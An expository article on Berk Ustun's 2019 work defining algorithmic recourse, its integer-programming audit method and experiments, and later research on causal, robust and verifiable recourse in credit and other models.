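# Berk Ustun's work on recourse and its influence on explainable AI and policy

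## What the 2019 paper defined and built

When a lender uses a statistical model to score loan applications, a rejected applicant can sometimes open a savings account or pay bills on time for a few months, then reapply and be approved. But the model's decision may depend on facts the applicant can't change, in which case they will be rejected for as long as the lender uses that model.

In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu published a paper that defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing things the person can change. They also built a method that either finds such changes or proves that there are none. Researchers now call the study of this ability algorithmic recourse and count it as part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning concerned with making models' decisions understandable to people.

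Ustun is an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego who works on machine learning and optimisation for fields such as medicine, consumer finance and criminal justice. According to the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's profile *Berk Ustun*, he earned his doctorate at MIT, held research posts at Harvard and Google AI, and co-founded Petal, a company that uses machine learning to widen access to credit. The core of the method appeared a year before the full paper in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Spangher and Ustun, 2018), which set out the optimisation problem and a first experiment.

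### Recourse, transparency and counterfactual explanations

Some of a model's input variables, or features, such as income, are actionable, meaning that the person can change them. Others, such as age, are immutable. Classifying features takes some judgement. Spangher and Ustun give the example of a doctorate, which a person can gain but not lose, and they list marriage among the features that an auditor should not treat as actionable, although people do marry and divorce. A person's action set is all the changes open to them, written as constraints on the features.

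A small invented scoring rule shows what is at stake. The lender approves an applicant if

2 × (has savings account) + (on-time payments in the last three months, 0 to 3) − 3 × (ever defaulted) ≥ 3.

An applicant with no savings account, one on-time payment and no default scores 1. This person can gain approval by either opening a savings account or making two more on-time payments, since each option raises the score to 3. An applicant who has defaulted in the past can score at most 2, because a savings account and three on-time payments add 5 points and the default subtracts 3. This applicant has a fixed prediction, meaning one that no available action can change.

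The rule is about as transparent as a model can be, but reading it does not help the second applicant get approved, so transparency does not guarantee recourse. Spangher and Ustun trace the loss of recourse to ordinary modelling choices, such as the cut-off and the choice of features, which they think regulators would find hard to police. Had the lender approved at 2 points, the second applicant could have qualified with exactly that score. If the lender instead replaced "ever defaulted" with "recently defaulted", the applicant still could not get past 2 points while the default counted as recent. Once it no longer did, the deduction would disappear, and the savings account and on-time payments would again be enough.

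Recourse also differs from a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ to change the model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations as something a company could offer without disclosing how its model works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan if their income had been £45,000. Wachter and his colleagues hoped that such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change before the next one, whereas recourse concerns only the last of these aims.

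One of Wachter and colleagues' own experiments shows the difference. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from a student's race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For two Black students, the answer included being white. This is useful evidence for someone contesting the decision, because it shows that the prediction depends on race, but it is useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues mention that whether a feature can be changed matters in choosing which counterfactuals to present, but their procedure looks for a point close to the person's actual values at which the model's output matches the target, regardless of which features have to change.

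Spangher and Ustun objected to using Wachter and colleagues' procedure for audits, arguing that it cannot restrict changes to actionable ones and that it considers only differences between points in the training data. The first objection seems too strong. To stop the search from returning fractional values for race, Wachter and colleagues ran it separately with race fixed at each value, and the same method could hold race at the student's real value. The second objection does not fit the published method, which searches over synthetic points and uses the data mainly to scale distances. A more important limitation is that the search starts from random points and improves them in small steps, so if it finds nothing, an auditor cannot tell whether the person lacks recourse or the search missed it.

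The optimisation side of the work has roots in an older line of research called inverse classification. In *The Inverse Classification Problem*, Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2010) asked which features a record should have to end up in a desired class. MC-SC2's bibliography *Publications about: inverse classification* lists a cost-minimising version by Mannino and Koushik from 2000. The closest precursor is *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers* (Lash, Lin and colleagues, 2016), which opens with a person who has failed to get a loan and wonders what to do differently. Its method separates changeable from unchangeable features, assigns a cost to each unit of change, and looks for the changes that most improve the prediction within a budget. It also allows for features that change as a consequence of others, as blood glucose does with diet. In a medical example,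 the recommended changes cut one patient's predicted risk of cardiovascular disease from 32% to 3%. A companion paper, *Generalized Inverse Classification* (Lash, Lin and colleagues, 2016), used heuristics to extend the framework to any kind of classifier.

Neither actionable features nor individual costs were new in 2019, and Spangher and Ustun described their work as a new application of inverse classification. Earlier researchers wanted good recommendations, but Ustun and his co-authors wanted to audit the model, so they needed a method that could reliably establish when a person had no recourse.

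### The optimisation problem

Write x for a person's feature values, a for a set of changes to them, and f for the model, which returns +1 for the desired outcome and −1 otherwise. A(x) is the person's action set. The problem is then to

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

The solution to the problem, if one exists, is the easiest way for this person to obtain the outcome. Otherwise, the person has no recourse.

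The method covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. For these models, it can be quite easy to check that a person has no recourse. When features move independently, the best attainable score is the current score plus the largest gain possible from each actionable feature, which is how the defaulter's best score came out at 2. If everyone could change every feature at will, any rejected person could take on the feature values of someone the model approves. Even one feature with a nonzero weight is enough if people can raise or lower it without limit. A loss of recourse can therefore come from immutable features or from limits on how far people can change the others.

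Real action sets are more complicated because changes depend on one another. An auditor may want to allow at most two changes at a time, or a change in one feature or another but not both. Ustun, Spangher and Liu therefore state the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature has a list of permitted changes, including no change, and each option on the list has a variable that equals 1 if the program selects it and 0 if not. Exactly one variable per feature must equal 1. Further restrictions become simple inequalities in these variables.

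A solver for such programs can avoid trying every combination. It splits the possibilities into cases and computes an optimistic bound for each, typically by letting the variables take fractional values. If even that bound falls short of approval, no action in that case can succeed, and the solver discards the whole case. If it discards every case without finding an action, its verdict of "infeasible" amounts to a proof that no action in the set would lead to approval. Spangher and Ustun report that a commercial solver takes a second or less per person.

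Menus require a continuous feature such as income to change in steps. For features that vary independently within fixed ranges, the 2019 paper proves that using steps does not affect whether an audit finds recourse, as long as each menu includes the ends of the range. It also bounds the resulting error in the cost of recourse, and this error shrinks as the steps get finer. These results depend on an accurate action set. An auditor who lists something as actionable when a person cannot change it will certify recourse that does not exist.

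A dollar of income and a month of on-time payment can't be compared directly, so the paper measures costs in percentiles, which give a person's rank on a feature within the target population. For audits, the cost of an action is the largest percentile shift it requires in any one feature. A minimum cost of 0.25 means that every successful action moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Unless an expert adjusts the weights, this measure assumes, for convenience rather than from evidence, that a shift of a given size is equally hard in every feature.

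For advice to individuals the paper proposes a different measure, which adds up logarithms so that the same shift costs more near the top. For a rise from percentile p to percentile q, with both written as fractions, the cost should be log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Moving income from the 50th to the 55th percentile then costs about 0.11, and moving it from the 90th to the 95th costs about 0.69. (The printed formula has the fraction the other way up, which would give improvements a negative cost.)

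A single solution may be impossible for reasons that only the applicant knows, so the method solves the problem repeatedly. After each round, it adds a constraint that rules out the combination of features it just changed, and it stops when it has enough answers or no combination is left. The resulting list of alternatives, each of which would reverse the rejection, is called a flipset. For the first applicant under the invented rule, it would contain the savings account as one option and the two further payments as another. If the procedure continued, it would also return a savings account plus one further payment, which changes a different combination of features but is more than the applicant needs to do.

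Auditing a model means solving the problem for every rejected person in a sample to find what share of them have recourse and how the costs are spread among them.

### The three experiments

The first experiment used records of 30,000 credit card holders, with 16 features, to predict who would default on the next payment. Only education and patterns of spending and payment counted as actionable, and education could only increase. The researchers trained a series of logistic regression models, a standard kind of linear classifier, with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that drives some weights to zero. Developers usually tune this penalty for accuracy, but here it had little effect on the error rate and a large effect on recourse. With weak penalties, everyone had recourse. As the penalty grew, actionable features dropped out of the model, some people lost recourse,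 and the median cost of recourse among those who still had it rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu reran the audit with a feature marked first as immutable and then as actionable, and so traced the loss to an indicator of whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggested replacing it with a record of recent default. They claimed only that routine tuning can reduce recourse without anyone noticing, not that regularisation does so in general. In one flipset from the same data, a rejected person could obtain credit by raising the most recent payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having two months with a zero balance in the last six instead of one.

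The second experiment imitated a known problem in American credit scoring. Young adults often have too little credit history to qualify for loans, so they are scarce in the data lenders use to build their models. The researchers took a dataset of 150,000 people, trained a baseline model on 112,500 of them, and trained a second model on the same group without the 14,380 people under 35. They set each model's cut-off so that 10% of examples received the desired outcome, and kept the action set and the cost function the same. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the baseline model and 0.66 under the second, so the typical young adult would have had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles under the second model. Other age groups showed smaller differences. This is the most telling of the three results because little besides the missing young people could explain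 the gap.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained a model without sex as a feature to test whether recourse could still be unequal between men and women. They used the processed version of the German credit data, which has 1,000 loans and 26 features. They then compared men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk, and found that the cost of recourse differed between them.

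This comparison does not hold up as a finding about men and women because the dataset's original documentation, as was discovered later, gave the wrong meaning for the variable that combines sex and marital status. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from November of that year, explains that single men share a code with women who are not single, so sex cannot be recovered from the variable. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of fairness research data, calls experiments that extract sex from this dataset "noisy at best". The model also took "single" as an input, which must come from the same variable. The comparison still demonstrates how to audit for unequal recourse, given data that record the groups correctly.

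### Limits the authors stated

The most serious limit on wider use of the method was that it worked only for linear models. Ustun, Spangher and Liu suggested approximating a more complicated model with a linear one around a given person's features. That might find useful actions, but it would not prove that none exist, which was the method's main purpose.

Flipsets list only the features to change, and a person who follows the advice may meanwhile let another feature worsen. Under the invented rule, the first applicant might open the savings account, as the flipset suggests, but then miss payments until none of the last three months counts as on time. The score would be 2, and the lender would refuse again. The paper suggests listing the features that must stay as they are, or recommending changes that take the score far enough past the cut-off to leave a margin for accidents.

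Flipsets also pose a risk to lenders, because each one reveals something about the model's decision boundary, and an outsider with enough of them could reconstruct it. The paper cites a German campaign to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score from data contributed by the public, and proposes calculating the minimum number of disclosed actions a reconstruction would require so that lenders could judge the risk.

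The authors wanted policymakers to treat recourse as a goal in its own right but conceded that telling people how to get approved can hurt them. An action may change the prediction without making the person more likely to repay, and a borrower who then defaults is worse off. In the second experiment, the baseline model gave a positive weight to the number of times a person had been 60 to 89 days late with a payment, so the flipset for a 28-year-old includes raising that number from 0 to 1, which no lender would want to recommend. The paper proposes keeping only actions that are also likely to improve the true outcome, but identifying them requires a causal model or an estimate of each action's effect on repayment, and a classifier trained to predict default provides neither.

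## How later research changed the method

The 2019 method gives the right answer only if changing one feature doesn't affect the others, the lender still uses the same model when the person reapplies, and the person does exactly what the advice says. Later researchers dropped these assumptions one by one, but their methods usually required more effort from the applicant or causal knowledge that lenders seldom have. Ustun's later work extended the audit to nonlinear models.

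### Features that change together

A third applicant under the invented rule has no savings account, no recent on-time payments and no default, and scores 0. If features change independently, opening an account raises the score only to 2, so the applicant needs either three on-time payments or an account plus one on-time payment. But if the account comes with automatic bill payment, and this produces one on-time payment that the applicant would otherwise have missed, opening the account is enough. The independent calculation therefore overstates what the applicant must do.

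Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, built such effects into the optimisation problem. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that expresses each feature as a function of its causes plus a remainder specific to the person. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom salary + 5 × bank balance reaches $225,000, and people save 30% of their salary, so balance = 0.3 × salary + remainder. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. If the features are treated as independent, the applicant needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings.

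The causal calculation first finds the applicant's remainder, 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500, then sets the salary to a new value and recomputes the balance with the remainder unchanged. Each additional dollar of salary now counts once directly and 1.5 times through savings, so a rise of $10,000 closes the gap. In the notation of the 2019 problem, the condition f(x + a) = +1 becomes f(xₐ) = +1, where xₐ denotes the feature values after the action has had its effects.

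Karimi and colleagues prove that the best advice that accounts for causal links between features never takes more effort to follow than successful advice that treats the features as independent. For 50 rejected people in the German credit data, the actions recommended by earlier methods took 39% more effort on average than the causal ones when the lender used logistic regression, and 65% more when it used a decision tree. These figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement, because the researchers calculated them inside a causal model that they had fitted themselves by linear regression, and one of its four variables is sex, which the dataset does not record reliably.

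Side effects can also keep advice from working, as when an applicant opens an account with money that would have paid a bill. The 2019 paper could only warn about such effects, but a causal model can predict some of them. A causal model also distinguishes features that nobody can change from those that people can change only indirectly, such as a credit score that depends on salary and savings. An audit that holds every non-actionable feature constant may therefore report that a person's prediction cannot change when that person could win approval.

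The shift to causal models had precursors. Lash and colleagues had allowed for features that change indirectly in 2016, and *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) showed how to adapt its search algorithm to a causal model some months before the work of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera added a general formulation in which the person chooses actions and the causal model's equations determine the consequences.

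In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, however much data they collect. Data show how some people fare with an account and others without one, but never how the same person fares both ways. If a trial found that an account gives half of people like the third applicant one more on-time payment, it would not show which half this applicant belongs to, so the applicant's score after opening the account could be 3 or 2.

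Their remedy accepts an action only if the model's expected output, minus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation, still clears the cut-off. One version averages over many equations that fit the data. Another needs only a diagram of which features cause which, and estimates the average effect on people who share the features that the action cannot affect. For the third applicant, the recommendation would again be the account plus one deliberate on-time payment, which works whether or not automatic payment helps.

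They tested this on a simulated loan population, where they knew the true equations. With a linear classifier, advice based on a fitted linear causal model worked for only 19% of people. Averaging over possible equations raised this to 100%, while the average size of the recommended changes rose from 15.4 to 18.0 on a scale based on each feature's range. The 19% was the worst result in the comparison. Advice from the same causal model worked for 80% of people when the lender used a neural network and 94% when it used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. All the methods assume that the causal diagram is correct and that no hidden factor influences two features.

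### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

Ustun, Spangher and Liu had warned that an action recommended by their method may win approval without making the person more likely to repay. A correct causal model of the features does not solve this problem. Suppose savings accounts predict repayment only because careful people tend to open them. Opening an empty account would then add 2 points to anyone's score without improving their ability to repay.

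König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) responded in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* by changing the constraint. They look for the least demanding action that gives the person a high enough probability of the good outcome itself, whatever the current model predicts. This limits the advice to causes of the outcome, so it would leave out the empty account and might recommend paying down debt instead.

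A rejected applicant still wants to be approved, so König and his co-authors derive a guarantee. Let γ be the probability that the action brings about the good outcome, t the cut-off, and η the probability of approval afterwards. If the model's predictions remain accurate on average after the action, their average is γ. Approved people contribute at most 1 each to that average and rejected people at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which rearranges to

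η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of approval is at least 90%.

One of their experiments simulates an employer that predicts programmers' skill from their experience, their degree and their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the simulation, experience and degrees cause skill, while GitHub activity results from it. Both ordinary counterfactual advice and causal advice in the style of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera recommended increasing GitHub activity. The original model then accepted everyone who followed the advice, though none had become skilled. Improvement-focused advice made 93% to 98% of people skilled, and the model accepted about as many. It also required far more effort, between 4.7 and 11.2 on the researchers' scale against 1.3 for counterfactual advice, because people had to earn degrees or gain experience.

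Whether recourse should require real improvement depends on whose interests count. König and colleagues argue that a company that guarantees approval for cosmetic changes makes a "binding commitment to misclassification", and that real improvement also benefits applicants because any accurate future model will reward it. They concede that gaming may be justified when the model performs a morally questionable task. This approach is hard to apply because it requires causal knowledge of the outcome as well as the features.

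### When the lender changes the model

If the lender raises the cut-off from 3 to 4, an applicant who opened the savings account has only 3 points and is rejected again. Someone who chose on-time payments is worse off, because these can never contribute more than 3 points. Opening an account and making one further payment gives exactly 4 points. This item in the flipset was superfluous under the original rule, but it is the only one of the three that still leads to approval.

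Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for such advice deliberately. Their method, ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), chooses the new feature values x′ by solving

minimise over x′ the maximum of J(x′, θ) over all θ with ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ α.

Here θ₀ holds the current model's parameters, α limits how far they may move, and J combines the cost of the recommended change with a penalty for falling short of approval. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes an algorithm that starts from the person's current values. It finds the permitted model that is worst for the candidate advice, moves the advice a small step in the direction that lowers J for that model, and repeats until the advice settles. The approach comes from adversarial training, in which developers train a model against the most damaging inputs they can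 find. For complicated models, the search for the worst case may find only a local maximum, so the advice can be less robust than α suggests.

Much depends on α, the most that the cut-off and each weight in the invented rule can move. If α is 0.25, then in the worst case an account counts for 1.75 points, each on-time payment counts for 0.75, and approval takes 3.25. An account and two on-time payments in total reach exactly 3.25. If α is 0.5, even an account and three payments give only 3 points against a cut-off of 3.5, so the first applicant has no robust recourse.

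Ordinary advice fails more often in some settings than in others. In their experiments on improvement-focused recourse, König and colleagues also checked whether people who followed the advice would get the favourable decision from other models of similar accuracy fitted to the same data. In three of four test settings, counterfactual and causal advice failed between 14% and 40% of the time. In the fourth, a simulated Covid screening model, it failed at most 9% of the time. A lender can therefore invalidate its advice by routinely refitting its model, even if its customers and policy stay the same.

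Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju prove a limit on how much more change robust advice can require, but the total can still be very large. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that, for linear models, ROAR changed at least half of the features and moved people up to 30 times as far as the paper's method did. For a neural network, the average recommended move could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROAR, since the paper's method protects against people carrying out advice inexactly, not against a changed model. Even so, few applicants could follow such advice. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) continues work on the problem within the same framework, proposing new algorithms for model changes of limited size and comparing them with ROAR.

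A limit on the size of the change helps little when the advice causes the change. If enough applicants open empty accounts to qualify for loans, account holders will no longer be more likely to repay than other people. A retrained model might then cut the weight on accounts from 2 to 0, and the first applicant, now with an account, would be back at 1 point. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) analyse this feedback in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They ask whether people who would be accepted by the old model after following its advice would also be accepted by the best model retrained on data that include them.

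In one test, researchers used real college data and an assumed causal diagram to predict first-year grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed counterfactual or causal advice, but did not change among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had set up the test so that changing a consequence of ability took less effort than changing a cause, so the result shows that a large drop is possible but doesn't estimate the drop for a typical lender.

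Advice to change the causes of an outcome is safer, but it can also fail when the model is retrained. König and colleagues construct a case in which an employer rejects only applicants who lack both a degree and GitHub activity. These applicants also tend to lack autonomy, which the employer cannot observe. If they all earn degrees, the average autonomy of graduates falls, and a retrained model may reject graduates. In the experiments, however, the acceptance rate for improvement-focused advice did not fall in any setting.

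### When people follow advice imperfectly

People also sometimes fail to carry out the advice. Suppose each planned payment has an independent 10% chance of not being made on time. If the first applicant opens the account, one on-time payment is still needed, so this option fails 10% of the time. Without the account, all three payments must be on time, so that option fails 27% of the time. If the applicant opens the account and plans two payments, only one has to be on time, so the option fails 1% of the time.

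*Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) lets the person choose an acceptable failure rate, then searches for advice that meets it and takes little effort to follow. An applicant willing to accept a 10% risk could just open the account, while one who wanted at most 5% would also have to make the payment. This gives the applicant a say in a trade-off that ROAR sets through α. The guarantee covers small deviations from the recommended values under the present model, so it would not protect applicants if the lender raised the cut-off.

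### Training for recourse and proving its absence

All this advice depends on the person having some action that works. One response, from Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani, is to train models so that rejected people have recourse. RoCourseNet trains the model and robust advice together. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* describes it as a close relative of its own approach.

The other response is to check models that already exist. The 2019 method could prove that a person had no recourse, but only under a linear classifier. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), by Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues including Ustun, removed this restriction by separating the person's options from the model. It calls the task recourse verification and carries it out by listing the person's reachable set, which is all the feature values they can reach through their available actions.

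An applicant with a past default and no savings account has eight reachable points under the invented rule, because they can have an account or not and make zero to three on-time payments. An auditor submits all eight to the model. The best score is 2, so the model rejects every one, which proves that the prediction is fixed. The auditor doesn't need access to the weights and can test any other model on the same eight points.

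In practice, reachable sets can be enormous. The procedure lists the permitted actions one at a time with an integer program, much as the 2019 method builds a flipset. To keep the task manageable, it splits the features into groups that do not constrain one another, lists the options within each group, and combines them. In the example, it would list two values for the account and four for payments, which give eight combinations. If time runs out, a partial list can still prove that someone has recourse if the model approves one of the points on it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

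An auditor can sometimes confirm that an applicant has recourse without querying the model. Suppose 100 people in a dataset repaid their loans, and ten of them have feature values within the applicant's reachable set. Any model that wrongly rejects fewer than ten of the 100 must approve at least one of those ten, so the applicant has recourse under every such model.

Kothari and colleagues audited three kinds of model on three credit datasets. One dataset, HELOC, contains applications for home-equity credit and was released by the credit-scoring company FICO. They imposed only constraints that hold for everyone, such as that people cannot grow younger and that someone who gains two years of account history also ages two years. The table gives the share of rejected people who had no recourse. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

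| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender's choice between them could cut the share of rejected applicants with fixed predictions by nine percentage points. But no type of model is safest on every dataset. The random forest did worst on two of the datasets and left almost nobody without recourse on the third.

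Under logistic regression on HELOC, the 2019 tool gave 41.1% of rejected people advice that broke at least one constraint. It offered an action to 85.9% of all rejected people, although only 77.8% had recourse. Since it never missed an action that existed, about 8% of rejected people received advice when nothing could have helped them, and another 33% received impossible advice although a possible action existed. An integer program can express links between features, but the tool in this comparison enforced only constraints on individual features. When the researchers specified only which features had to be whole numbers and which could move in just one direction, recourse appeared to exist for about 99% of people.

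DiCE, a widely used tool for generating counterfactual explanations, also missed actions that existed. For people whom an XGBoost model rejected on the HELOC dataset, it found no action in 42.7% of cases, and an action existed in about half of those cases. A lender who saw only the error message could not have told whether an action existed.

A fixed prediction can also go uncorrected, because lenders learn whether people repay only if they approve them. If a model will always reject someone, the lender can never find out that the rejection was a mistake. Kothari and colleagues construct a small example in which the most accurate classifier rejects every repeat applicant aged 60 or over. These 42 people cannot become younger or undo an earlier application, and 15 would have repaid.

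The 2023 method covers features with a limited number of values, so the researchers had to divide continuous ones such as income into bands. They suggest sampling for continuous features, which would give only a probabilistic guarantee that no action works. The method also handles only side effects that are certain, such as ageing, and not the uncertain ones that Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues studied. The shares in the table are minimums because the audit used only constraints that apply to everyone, so it counts a person as having recourse even if their own circumstances rule out every action on the list.

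## How far the terms and methods spread

Citation counts are only a rough guide to the 2019 paper's influence, because an index may confuse it with the 2018 workshop paper of the same title, and a total does not show what the citing authors took from it. Some took the concept. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024), for example, credits the 2019 paper with the idea of actionable recourse but addresses a different problem, how to estimate the cost of each change. Others compared the method with newer ones, as Kothari and colleagues did in 2023 and Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues did in *CARLA* (2021), a software library for comparing recourse methods. Still others mention the paper in passing. In *Recourse Bench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) cite it as an example of methods that rely on general-purpose solvers, but do not run its method. These few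 examples cannot show how common each use is.

### How the meaning of recourse shifted

By 2020 researchers were already using the word "recourse" in several senses. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) list Ustun's definition of recourse as an ability alongside two alternatives. One, from *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse*, is "an actionable set of changes" that would improve a person's outcome. The other is "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies".

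Under Ustun's definition, an applicant who could win approval by opening a savings account has recourse even if the lender never mentions that option. If recourse is instead defined as a set of changes, it is closer to advice on how to get approved. The definition that includes bureaucracies covers an official correcting a mistake, which requires no change from the applicant.

Karimi and colleagues proposed their own definition, under which a person has recourse if they can understand the decision and act to improve their situation. A lender would then have to explain why it refused the loan and recommend what to do next. This definition makes explanation part of recourse again. Ustun, Spangher and Liu had tried to separate the two, arguing that the actions that reverse a prediction do not reveal the main reasons for it.

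The survey's main distinction is between these explanations and recommendations. An explanation gives feature values that would have led to approval, so it requires knowing only the model. A recommendation gives actions that would produce such values, so it also requires knowing how the features affect one another. For the applicant whose new account would bring automatic payment, a correct explanation is that the lender would have approved someone with an account and one on-time payment. The right recommendation may be just to open the account, since the on-time payment would follow.

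By this standard, the 2019 method presents explanations as recommendations, because it assumes a person can change each feature independently. Karimi and colleagues found that most of the literature did the same. They also adopted the word "flipset", but used it to mean a set of actions to carry out, whereas in the 2019 paper it means a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough.

Their table of methods has 60 entries. Ten date from before September 2018, when the first preprint of the 2019 paper appeared, and 49 came later. The field grew after the paper, but Wachter and colleagues had published theirs only ten months earlier, so the dates are not enough to tell which paper prompted the growth. One of the ten earlier methods, OAE from 2015, used integer linear programming, so Ustun and his co-authors did not introduce that technique to the problem, though they put it to a new use in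 auditing.

It is unclear who first used the phrase "algorithmic recourse". The abstracts of the 2018 and 2019 papers contain only "recourse" and "actionable recourse". In 2020 Karimi and various co-authors put "algorithmic recourse" in the titles of three papers, including the survey, which probably did much to establish the phrase.

In a second survey, *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) reviewed 39 papers and concluded that the difference between recourse and counterfactual explanations "has blurred", since newer methods also restrict changes to actionable ones. This is a fair description of methods that recommend changes, but it overlooks the 2019 paper's other requirement, a proof that no action exists when that is the case. Tools such as DiCE do not give this proof.

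The word "recourse" spread, but often without Ustun's definition. The survey's published version came out in 2024 with a longer title, which *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives as "Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourses for machine learning". The plural "recourses" fits the newer usage, in which a recourse is something a method produces. Pawelczyk and colleagues had gone further in 2021, describing "recourse" as the community's name for counterfactual explanations in systems that involve people.

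### The 2021 workshop

Recourse research had its own workshop on 24 July 2021 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Ustun had presented recourse as a way to protect consumers at another ICML workshop the year before, in the talk *Actionable Recourse in Machine Learning*. ICML lists the 2021 organisers as Stratis Tsirtsis, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Ana Lucic, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, Isabel Valera and Hima Lakkaraju. None of them had worked on the 2019 paper, so other research groups had taken up the subject by then.

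The organizers asked what practical, legal and ethical considerations decision-makers face when they provide recourse, how people understand and act on the advice, and which advances in explainability and causality recourse requires. They acknowledged that recourse methods were common in the literature but "difficult to operationalize in practice". The programme included talks on ROAR and CARLA, and Sandra Wachter gave a keynote on recourse in the legal sense.

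All three questions concern how to provide recourse. Ustun's keynote, *On Predictions without Recourse* (2021), dealt with people who have none. Ustun called predictions without recourse one of the most significant things an audit can find, and argued for ensuring that recourse is possible even where an institution may not wish to provide it. For instance, a lender might keep its advice private to discourage gaming but still want to know whether its model leaves some applicants with no way to ever be approved. Kothari and colleagues developed this theme two years later.

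### Shared software and benchmarks

Ustun's own software package has had a small following. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, it dates from July 2018 and was last updated in January 2021. By March 2024, 75 GitHub users had bookmarked it and 17 had copied it to make their own version.

The CARLA library gave researchers a second way to use the method. Pawelczyk and colleagues built it because people tended to choose whichever method had usable code, and they compared 11 methods on three datasets. Two of the 11, AR and AR-LIME, came from the 2019 paper. AR is the original method for linear models, and AR-LIME extends it to other models by using a tool called LIME to fit a simple linear model around one person's features. The integer program then looks for an action that reverses the linear model's prediction, in the hope that the action will also reverse the real model's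 prediction.

This was close to what the 2019 paper had suggested for nonlinear models, and it worked badly. With a neural network, AR-LIME produced a successful change for 28% of people in the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict high income, and for 7% in Give Me Some Credit. Most other methods succeeded for everyone or nearly everyone. AR and AR-LIME did well on another measure, since they and DiCE changed the fewest features.

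AR's results on logistic regression are harder to interpret. It succeeded for 52% of people on Adult and 39% on Give Me Some Credit. CARLA's success rate counts only changes that reverse the prediction, so correctly proving that someone has no recourse lowers AR's score as much as missing an available action. This probably explains only some of AR's failures, because Growing Spheres, a method that samples random points at increasing distances from the person, found a change for everyone and rarely altered a feature that the researchers had marked as immutable. AR may have worked with tighter limits on the remaining features, or CARLA may have run it incorrectly. The second explanation is plausible because AR's recommendations also changed some immutable features, which the method is designed to prevent.

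Ahmed and colleagues criticise CARLA for having no systematic check that its versions of the methods reproduce the original results. For each method in Recourse Bench, they identify the original paper's main claims and test whether their implementation supports those claims. The benchmark covers 27 methods, four datasets and four types of model, with at most 50 rejected people in each test.

They found that no method was best overall. On their version of COMPAS, a reoffending dataset, ROAR changed all seven features under a linear model, while Wachter and colleagues' method changed one. Results also depended heavily on the type of model. LARR, a recent method, succeeded for everyone on COMPAS with the linear model and for nobody with a neural network.

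Their test of whether advice still works after the model changes is less convincing. It uses the German credit data to represent the present and the South German credit data to represent the future. With a neural network, ROAR's advice worked in both for 68% of people. But the South German data are a corrected release of the German data, so the test measures the effect of correcting errors in the records more than any change in borrowers over time.

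The 2019 method is not among the 27 methods in the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues note that solver-based methods offer guarantees but often become too slow for large datasets or complex models, although they include several newer ones. The benchmark's scoring gives no credit for proving that a person lacks recourse, so it would not have tested the 2019 method's main advantage.

### Explanations written by language models

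The idea has since spread from linear classifiers to explanations written by language models. Organisations increasingly use these models to tell people why a set of rules led to a refusal. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether acting on such explanations would help, and cited Ustun's work for the idea that people should learn what they could change. The study scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models across seven rule systems. Four of these control access to software, and the others decide eligibility for American food assistance, public housing and student aid.

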